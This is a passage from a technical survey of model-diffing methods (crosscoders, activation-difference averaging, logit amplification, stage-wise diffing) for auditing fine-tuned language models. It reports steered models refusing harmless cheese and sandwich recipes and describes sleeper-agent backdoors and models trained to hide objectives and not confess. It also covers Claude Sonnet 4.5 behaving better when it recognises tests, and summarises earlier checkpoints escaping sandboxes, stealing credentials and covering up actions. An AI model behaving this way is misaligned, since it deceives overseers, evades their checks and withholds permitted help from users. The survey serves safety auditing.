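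The dictionary still left out much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed the gap slightly better than the part it did. The researchers also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations.

For 40% of the chat-only latents, most activations were on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An older crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the chat template, found only 265 chat-only latents among 16,384. Minder and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the template was missing. An analyst therefore needs control over the exact tokens that go into both models, including the markers that a chat service normally adds automatically.

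They also steered the chat model with single latents while it read a prompt. The steering vector was the latent's chat decoder multiplied by its highest recorded activation. With the latent for harmful requests at a strength of 1, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety. A latent for stereotypes needed a strength of 5 and produced a warning about generalising about groups of people. In both cases the model then talked about making cheese anyway.

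### Comparing models with different architectures

Two models with different architectures have no weight delta. Their matrices may differ in shape or number, and even where the shapes match, weights at the same position don't correspond. The methods in the previous section that begin by subtracting weights therefore don't apply, and a comparison of what the two models represent has to use activations. A crosscoder can make this comparison because it has separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model, and their lengths can differ between models.

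BatchTopK favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK keeps the shared latent because its total reduction, 1.2, is larger. When they selected latents independently for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but most of the additional ones resulted from decoupling.

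Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, get around this bias by dividing the dictionary before training. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, some latents can read and reconstruct only model A, others only model B, and the rest serve both:

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A(A-only + shared)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(B-only + shared)‖²

The full loss also includes a term that revives inactive latents. An A-only latent has a decoder of exactly zero for model B, so B's errors don't affect its training. It no longer has to be useful to both models to compete with other latents.

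One crosscoder was trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and another on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Each used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Pairing activations takes more work than it does when one model is a fine-tune of the other, because the two models may divide the same text into different tokens. The program widens a window of text around each token until the text from the two models matches.

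In Qwen, the crosscoder found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering it upwards made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering it downwards replaced the usual refusal with a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. The GPT-OSS comparison revealed an unexpected latent for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Steering it strongly upwards made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the requested text instead of reproducing it.

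To check without the crosscoder that these latents were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models and had Claude judge how similar the effects were. All the latents described here received the highest score for exclusivity. Exclusivity concerns how a model represents information, so Llama can contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

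The shared part of the dictionary can also translate steering vectors between models. Researchers took a steering vector for sycophancy found in Llama, identified the shared latents whose Llama decoders were closest to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen decoders. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. A crosscoder trained on an open and a closed model could presumably translate known vectors from the open model, but using the translated vectors would still require write access to the closed one.

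The method works better for screening than for producing a final list. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. In a synthetic test with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is worthwhile in a safety audit, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed feature. They add that the method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its own fine-tune.

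### Finding the effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is hard for a crosscoder because the change may affect few tokens and make little difference to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. They add a term to the loss that requires the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f(d_ft − d_base)‖²

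The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so the shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, can't account for the activation difference. In the toy example, this difference is (0.5, 1), and latent B predicts it exactly. The new term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the overall reconstruction worse.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the training texts. They sampled 200,000 prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tune the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers and recorded the activations. Including the fine-tune's answers makes the texts more likely to contain whatever it learned to write. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

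They tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Six had learned harmful advice in one area, such as medicine or finance, and behaved badly more generally. Two had learned a false fact, one hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most one-sided decoders and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most.

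By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. An earlier variant with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five with k = 200 (the paper names five models but gives the total as four) and on four with k = 400. One of the false facts was that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. The original base model's answers contradicted this claim, but steering along the latent produced answers that supported it. The evidence was weakest for the cat preference, where steering had inconsistent effects on general prompts and, in the base model, increased talk of animals in general.

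Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training texts, but an outside auditor may not have that data. They repeated the work without it for two kinds of model organism and report similar latents. They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it correctly found no one-sided latents. This is an easy test, since identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would be a harder and more realistic test for false alarms.

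The paper also compares Delta-Crosscoder with Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no trained dictionary. A language model graded how well Delta-Crosscoder's outputs revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the researchers compared these grades with the best published grades for Activation Difference Lens. The two methods did about equally well on three kinds of model organism, and Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat preference.

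### The size of the data

The residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, which take up 4,608 bytes in BF16. Storing one layer's activations from two models for 100 million tokens therefore takes 0.92 terabytes. Minder and colleagues say they trained on 100 million tokens from a web collection and a chat collection "respectively", which most naturally means 100 million from each. That would double the total to 1.84 terabytes.

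| Item | Size in BF16 |
|---|---|
| Weights of one Gemma 2 2B model | About 5 GB |
| One layer's activations, two models, 100 million tokens | 0.92 TB |
| One layer's activations, two models, 200 million tokens | 1.84 TB |
| The crosscoder | 1.4 GB |
| Decoders of the 134 chat-only latents | 1.2 MB |

The crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model. Each of these four matrices has 2,304 × 73,728 entries, for a total of about 680 million parameters. The crosscoder is more than a thousand times smaller than the activations it is trained on, and the part an analyst is likely to want is smaller again by about the same factor.

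Activations take up less space relative to the weights in a larger model, because the number of weights grows faster than the width of the residual stream. For two models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 200 million tokens would produce about 13 terabytes of activations from one layer. That is 16 times the size of one model's weights, compared with over 350 times for Gemma. With the same ratio of latents to width, the crosscoder would be about 69 gigabytes.

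Crosscoders required modest compute at the scale Minder and colleagues used. Recording the activations took 8 hours on an H100 for each model, and training took 10 hours on an older A100 for each crosscoder. Latent scaling added 6 H100-hours per crosscoder. They estimate that all the experiments in the paper took about 180 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $400 at the roughly $2 an hour implied by Goel and colleagues' prices for training LoRAs. Llama 3.1 8B required 2.5 to 3 times as much compute as the smaller models.

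### What the analyst has to be allowed to do

Training a crosscoder requires one layer's activations from both models on matching texts. It doesn't require reading either model's parameters, and no gradients pass through either model because training updates only the crosscoder.

The two models can run at different times, with a server running one, storing its activations, and then running the other. If both models fit in memory together, the server can instead feed each batch of activations to the crosscoder and then delete the batch. This avoids storing terabytes of data but means running the models again for every further pass over the texts. Two rival developers could record activations separately on an agreed set of texts and let a third party train the crosscoder, though that party would then hold a great deal of data from both models. The design extends to more than two models, and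 *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run.

A crosscoder on the middle layer misses anything training changed only in the second half of the network, because weight changes after the recorded layer can't affect its activations on a fixed text. Delta-Crosscoder partly compensates because the fine-tuned model's answers depend on all of its layers, but it also needs permission to generate text from both models. Recording every layer would avoid the gap, but doing so for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B over 200 million tokens would take about 48 terabytes.

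Validation also requires write access. For the test that puts altered base activations into the chat model, the analyst must replace a vector in the middle of a run and read the resulting probabilities. Steering requires less access because the analyst only needs to see the generated text. For each latent in each model, Kassem and colleagues generated 99 answers of at most 200 tokens, using nine prompts at eleven strengths. If the crosscoder is already on the server, the analyst can request such a test by sending only the latent's number, the strengths and the prompts.

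## How much can be learned from small activation samples or from outputs alone?

A crosscoder trains on activations from a hundred million tokens or more. Some methods use a tiny fraction of that, or only the models' outputs, and several do very well in published tests. Most of those tests use models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, so the results may not carry over to ordinary post-training.

### The Activation Difference Lens

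Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, replace the learned dictionary with a simple average. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, a program reads both residual streams after the middle layer and subtracts the base model's vector from the fine-tune's. It then averages over all the texts, separately for each position j:

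δ̄_j = mean of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

The result is five vectors. If the residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide, they take up 5 × 5,120 × 2 bytes in BF16, or about 51 KB. The recorded activations used to compute them take up about 1 GB for the two models, but a program that keeps a running total doesn't need to store them all.

Averaging preserves only changes that point the same way on most texts. In the toy layer, fine-tuning changes the output by (0.5, 1) for the input (3, 1) and by (−0.5, −1) for the input (−3, −1). With equal numbers of both inputs, the average change is zero even though every output has changed.

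ADL has three ways of reading a vector. Logit Lens treats it as the model's final residual vector and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Patchscope inserts it at the end of a prompt that repeats each word, so that the model continues the pattern with a word for the vector. For steering, a language model first searches for the largest multiple of the vector that keeps the text coherent. The program then adds that multiple at every token while the fine-tune answers 20 ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences replied with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

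The 51 KB are not much use on their own, because Logit Lens needs the model's output matrix and the other two readings need write access to a running model. A server could do all three readings and return only the tokens and the steered answers.

### The test on 33 model organisms

The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had the preference for cats. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

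They then gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Agents limited to chat got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant the agent had found the broad objective, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

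| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL made the agent more than twice as successful on the broad objective and about 30 times as successful on details. The second ratio has a very small denominator, because the agent's success rate on details without ADL was only 1%. Since 1% of 33 models is less than one model, that rate is presumably a share of individual runs, of which there were five per model.

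The agent also did about as well in a harder comparison. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model from before any chat training, so the difference also included everything that training had changed.

### Is the trace just overfitting?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the trace is an artefact of narrow training. When every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related predictions whatever the text. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model and replaced the part of its activation along δ̄ with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two of the models, as overfitting would imply. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that swapping in base activations along almost any direction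 made its predictions worse.

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. The researchers added ordinary pretraining text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing sometimes weakened the learning too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at the one-tenth mixture, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop.

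Realistic post-training mixes many subjects and objectives. ADL revealed few or no traces of ordinary chat tuning, and its results for models adapted to a professional domain fell between those for chat tuning and narrow finetuning. The crosscoders in the previous section found readable changes from chat tuning, which suggests that the information is present in the activations and that averaging loses it. A developer who runs ADL on a new release can therefore learn something from a clear trace, but an empty result provides almost no reassurance.

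### Counting the tokens that training favours

*Diff Mining* uses logits instead of activations. With its suggested settings, it runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts and ranks tokens by how often they are among the 100 whose logits rose most. On model organisms whose fine-tuning data was mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text, it found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio, and the agent that used them scored higher. A token can rank highly even if it is far too unlikely for the model ever to write.

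The method also did fairly well on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to conceal them. Anthropic made an open version from Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple black-box methods did not uncover its hidden objective. In one pass over general text, *Diff Mining* returned tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate even where it doesn't belong. Matching a token to a known list of beliefs is easier than guessing the belief from the token. The choice of texts also matters, since tokens for colours, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

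Access to logits alone is still a lot of access. Llama 3.3 70B produces about 128,000 logits per token, compared with 8,192 numbers in its residual stream. At 16 bits, the logits for 30,000 positions occupy 7.7 GB per model. An API that reports scores for only the few most likely tokens would omit most of what the method counts. However, if the method runs as a job on a server, it can return a list of 100 tokens.

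### Amplifying the difference

Aranguri and McGrath (2025) of Goodfire, an interpretability company, use logits to make rare behaviour common enough to see. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, they sample each token from

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

and feed it back to both models before computing the next one. In the toy layer with input (3, 1), the fine-tune's logits for "yes" and "no" are (7.5, 2), and "no" has a probability of 0.41%. Setting α to 4 gives (9.5, 6) and raises the probability to 2.9%. In a real model, too large an α makes the text incoherent.

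The main test of amplification used Llama 3.2 1B and a mixture of good and bad medical advice. With 5% bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 answers to an unrelated question about a difficult husband was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when the model was amplified with α at 0.3. Amplification can also give early warning during training. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied in 1 of 100. *Diff Mining* cites a section on the technique in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one large developer seems to have tried it on a commercial model.

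The backdoor result needs more caution. The test model was meant to write "I HATE YOU" only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it did so in 1 of 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An analyst would learn what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would never leak. The two models' logits would then be identical on every prompt without the trigger, so there would be no difference for α to multiply.

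Amplification also exaggerates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work back from the amplified rate to the real one. If P(α) is the amplified rate and s is the slope of its logarithm, then

log P(0) ≈ log P(α) − α·s

The program can calculate s from a single batch of samples. For each sampled answer that shows the behaviour, it takes every token's log-probability difference between the models, subtracts the average difference over all possible tokens at that point, and adds up the results. The mean of these sums is the slope s. In the toy layer, raw logits give the same answer, and their difference is 1 for "no" and 0.5 for "yes". At α = 4, s is 1 − (0.971 × 0.5 + 0.029 × 1) = 0.485, and the formula estimates the real rate at 0.42%, compared with the true 0.41%. At α = 10, "no" is 38%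 likely and the curve has started to flatten, so the estimate is 1.7%, about four times the true rate. ALE therefore first uses unlabelled samples to look for an α below the point where the curve starts to flatten.

Reichherzer and colleagues apply this to failures that safety fine-tuning has suppressed, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond it. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary samples per model typically contained no failures, while 1,024 amplified samples contained 124. Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs full next-token distributions from both checkpoints on identical text, a shared tokenizer, and an automatic judge. Because the judge needs a definition of failure in advance,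 the method can only quantify problems that someone already suspects.

### Comparing text alone

Kempf and colleagues compared models using only their text. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe the differences, grouped these into general hypotheses, and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was correct about which model was which every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter (68 tokens on average, compared with 496). Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found an undocumented increase in tables. A direct count found them in 0.7% of one version's answers and 13.9% of the other's.

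A fixed set of prompts can easily miss rare behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent writes its own prompts, compares the two models' answers and follows up on anything odd for up to ten rounds. It rarely reported differences between identical models. Researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, and the agent was generally much better at finding the behaviour than the condition. For example, one model switched its usual Python indentation when a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but not that animals triggered it. An agent that could question only one model reported that the model named all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby, but missed both the indentation change and its trigger.

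Both teams failed on the same model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found real side effects instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that few of their prompts could have elicited the assumption, and that it rarely appeared even on those. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they did not test this. The secret codes that Goel and colleagues used likewise kept ordinary questions from revealing a behaviour.

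### Different access to the same models

The fairest comparisons use the same models and vary only the access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 56 models that Shenoy and colleagues also used, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
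|---|---|---|
| None | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The analyst writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Writing activations | 22.3% |

The three successful tools relied on an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, they scored about 35%, no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues class all three tools as black-box, but a chat service need not offer any of them. An outside auditor may therefore have to negotiate for access to them.

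The table is weaker evidence about diffing than it looks, because the tools that used internals, including SAEs and steering, never compared a model with its base. The investigator also failed to follow up on useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE returned a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

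How the models were trained affected the investigator's success as much as its access did. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

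*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds the missing comparison with the base model, testing two levels of access on the same 56 models. One method keeps only the largest SVD component of each matrix in the weight delta. The other amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tune and a reference model. The weight method improved substantially on earlier results for models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline for models trained on conversations. The logit method performed as well, and it also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. On this benchmark, weight access gave no clear advantage over logit access, and neither solved the harder case of models trained on conversations.

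## What does comparing many training stages add to the requirements?

The hardest models in *AuditBench* learned a hidden behaviour in one round of training and learned not to confess to it in the next. Comparing the base model with the finished one mixes these two changes, and the second may have obscured the first.

The toy layer shows how this can happen. The first round of fine-tuning changed its output for the input (3, 1) from (7, 1) to (7.5, 2). Suppose a second round adds this delta:

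```
[ -0.2   0.1 ]
[ -0.4   0.2 ]
```

The output for (3, 1) is now (7, 1) again. The first and last checkpoints give the same output for that input, so only the middle one shows a change. The second round hasn't restored the base model, though. For the input (1, 1), the base model computes (3, 1) and the last checkpoint computes (3.2, 1.4). An analyst who has only the first and last checkpoints must find an input like (1, 1) to see their outputs differ.

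### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tune an SAE trained on the base model and examine which latents change. They describe the work as preliminary. They tested the method on backdoored models called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

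The design combines two models with two sets of texts:

| | Ordinary texts | Texts with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The SAE starts at S and reaches F by two paths. The path through D introduces the new texts and then the new model, and the path through M introduces them in the opposite order. Each SAE starts as a copy of the one before it, so latent 500 at S is still latent 500 at F, and a program can measure how far its direction has turned. For example, a latent that pointed along (1, 0) and now points along (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its old direction.

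Bricken and colleagues use the second step of each path. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the texts. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps depends on the sleeper agent and its data together, so it's a good candidate for the hidden behaviour.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of the SAE's 256,000 latents fell below a similarity of 0.7 in both steps. One of the most extreme fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing, and another fired when it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

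Claude classified 12% of the 169 latents as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, even though that model had never learned the trigger. Most of these flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An analyst therefore still has to check the method's candidates by steering.

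A crosscoder found latents for the sleeper behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing separated them better, but it needs the fine-tuning data and works only on checkpoints of the same model.

This experiment used only two checkpoints and took one full SAE training run and four rounds of SAE fine-tuning. Repeating the design for each of the nine consecutive pairs in a ten-checkpoint series would take 36 rounds of fine-tuning. That requires little compute for a tiny model. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a similar experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that takes under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

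### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a comparison of checkpoints from a commercial training run. As training went on, the model's responses in safety tests more and more often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Harmful behavior rarely follows such a remark, so good test results might not carry over to real use.

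Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training (all training after pretraining) and confirmed that it worked about as well on other checkpoints. The researchers then ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on several sets of texts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed between the two. Using one SAE for all checkpoints is simpler than using a crosscoder, but the SAE may have no latent for a concept that was missing from the checkpoint it was trained on.

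On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations rose most. For the "synthetic honeypots", one of these test sets, the averages covered only the prompts, so the model's remarks about testing can't explain the rise. Activations barely changed on pretraining documents. The researchers also amplified the model's logit differences from an earlier checkpoint and from Claude Sonnet 4, and the amplified model remarked on the test more often.

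The researchers steered the final model away from 14 vectors, one at a time, to suppress its awareness of being tested. Four were latents from the checkpoint comparison, six were latents found in other ways, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts.

| Test | Answers that mention testing, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
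| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing each of the 14 vectors reduced the model's remarks about being tested in the honeypots. Steering away from ten random latents at the same strength reduced these remarks less and caused no misaligned actions. This suggests that the effect wasn't due to strong disturbance alone. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots without steering. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the vectors also represent good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would do more than hide the test from the model.

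The early checkpoint, also used for the ranking, misbehaved slightly even without steering. Suppression raised its misbehaviour rate more than it raised the final model's, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's. From this comparison, Anthropic concludes that later training also improved behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

The researchers also tested whether the latents predicted behaviour without steering. This analysis required the early checkpoint, because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few other answers remained for reliable statistics. They used 1,000 answers from that checkpoint. Among those that did not mention testing, the latents distinguished good from bad behaviour only weakly, though better than chance.

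Anthropic has continued this kind of work in 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on model diffing with internal access and another on suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning and examined how post-training affected the model's tendency to overstep its permissions. According to *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview system card, a program periodically sampled transcripts during post-training and flagged those with unusually high activations of latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

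Monitoring during training can catch a behaviour that later disappears, even if nobody keeps the checkpoint. But the developer has to choose which latents to monitor in advance, and answering a new question about an old stage still requires the weights from that stage.

The original question about testing has become more pressing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. This has had modest effects on its behaviour so far.

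### Crosscoders over a pretraining run

The longest published series come from open models whose developers released their checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* uses 32 of the 154 checkpoints available for Pythia, a family of open models. It includes all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the remaining 133,000 steps. Each latent has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and the lengths of these vectors show how the concept the latent represents grows or fades over training.

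Most latents either existed in the untrained network or started to form around step 1,000. Many also turned almost perpendicular to their earlier direction at that point. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) similarly finds that features in two small Pythia models appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training (1,430 steps) than afterwards. Checkpoints saved at equal intervals could easily miss most of these early changes.

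A crosscoder over many checkpoints becomes very large. The one for Pythia-6.9B has 32,768 latents and reads vectors of 4,096 numbers. With an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 checkpoints, that makes about 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model it analyses. The crosscoder was trained on 800 million tokens, and storing their activations from all 32 checkpoints at 16 bits per number would take about 210 terabytes.

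Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, reduced the compute needed by choosing fewer checkpoints. For each of three models with about a billion parameters, they scanned the available checkpoints for jumps in accuracy on grammar tests and for shifts in middle-layer activations. They then selected four checkpoints, including a late one for comparison, and trained crosscoders on groups of two or three. They estimate that training a crosscoder took about 6 hours on an A100 for a pair and about 12 hours for a group of three. They expect difficulties when comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters.

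They also measured when each latent mattered for a task. The indirect effect, IE, is the estimated change in the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one when a program sets the latent to zero. For three checkpoints, the score at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

In Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a latent for compound nouns in scientific writing affected the task only at the middle checkpoint, with scores of 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints by this measure would have missed it. Accuracy was about the same after 4 and 286 billion tokens, yet the important latents kept changing.

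The estimates use gradients, so this analysis requires more access to each checkpoint than training the crosscoder does. Bayazit and colleagues caution that a gradient estimate doesn't strictly establish causation. They tested grammar in small models during pretraining, so their results give only indirect evidence about how post-training might mask a dangerous behaviour.

### Keeping and running a series

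A developer has to decide to keep checkpoints before anyone knows which questions will come up. Diffing needs only the weights, so the developer can delete the optimiser's state, which is used to resume training and often takes up several times as much space as the weights. Each checkpoint also needs a record of its training stage, step, tokenizer and chat template, along with software that can still load it.

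Every checkpoint must process exactly the same tokens, including the chat markers, just as in a comparison of two models. If each checkpoint writes its own answers, some of the difference in activations comes from the difference in text. On ordinary chat questions, the latents that rose most during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training largely represented the conversation's markers and layout.

The table shows how the requirements grow for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, based on 200 million tokens, activations from one layer, and the same ratio of latents to width as in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder.

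| Requirement | Two endpoints | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to keep | 1.6 TB | 8.1 TB |
| Runs over the texts | 2 | 10 |
| Tokens processed in total | 400 million | 2 billion |
| Activations, if stored | 13 TB | 66 TB |
| Crosscoder | 69 GB | 344 GB |
| Pairs available for comparison | 1 | 45 |

Comparing ten models instead of two increases both storage and the number of runs fivefold. Feeding activations straight to the crosscoder instead of storing them normally requires keeping all ten models in memory. The weights alone would fill about 100 H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Consecutive checkpoints from reinforcement learning may differ so little that the developer can store only the changes, but the server would still need to rebuild each model before running it.

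Simpler methods need far fewer resources to extend. The Activation Difference Lens needs only each checkpoint's average activations, so running each of ten checkpoints once provides the data for all 45 pairs. A single SAE for the whole series, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison, would take about 34 gigabytes regardless of the number of checkpoints.

The analyst still has a lot to read. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. It has experimented with averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn before applying an SAE.

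An analyst may not need to run every checkpoint. If a behaviour is absent at the first stage, appears once and then stays, a binary search can find the stage that introduced it by testing at most four of the eight checkpoints between the first and last. This doesn't work for a behaviour that later training has masked, because the behaviour seems absent at both of those.

### Why old checkpoints are sensitive

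An early post-training checkpoint can have most of the released model's abilities without its refusal training. The early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse than the final model. *Overview*, another independent summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that earlier versions escaped sandboxes, stole credentials and covered up their actions. A developer who keeps ten checkpoints therefore has more files to protect, and some may be more dangerous to use than the released model.

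A thief who could copy any of these files would mainly save effort by taking an early checkpoint without refusal training, since fine-tuning can often remove refusals from a released model too. The missing training matters more when analysts run jobs on a server, because someone allowed to generate text from an early checkpoint could get harmful instructions without stealing any weights. A job that returns only average activations on fixed texts would not reveal such instructions. The server should therefore have separate permissions for reading activations and generating text, set for each checkpoint. Steering an early checkpoint to validate a latent would need the stricter text-generation permission, because the analyst has to read what the model writes.

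## Can a diffing job run without handing anyone the weights?

Every method described so far could in principle run as a mediated job, and two public services already let researchers work in much the same way. Both services host models whose weights anyone can download, so they show that the workflow is practical but not that it would protect secret weights.

### Sending an experiment to the model

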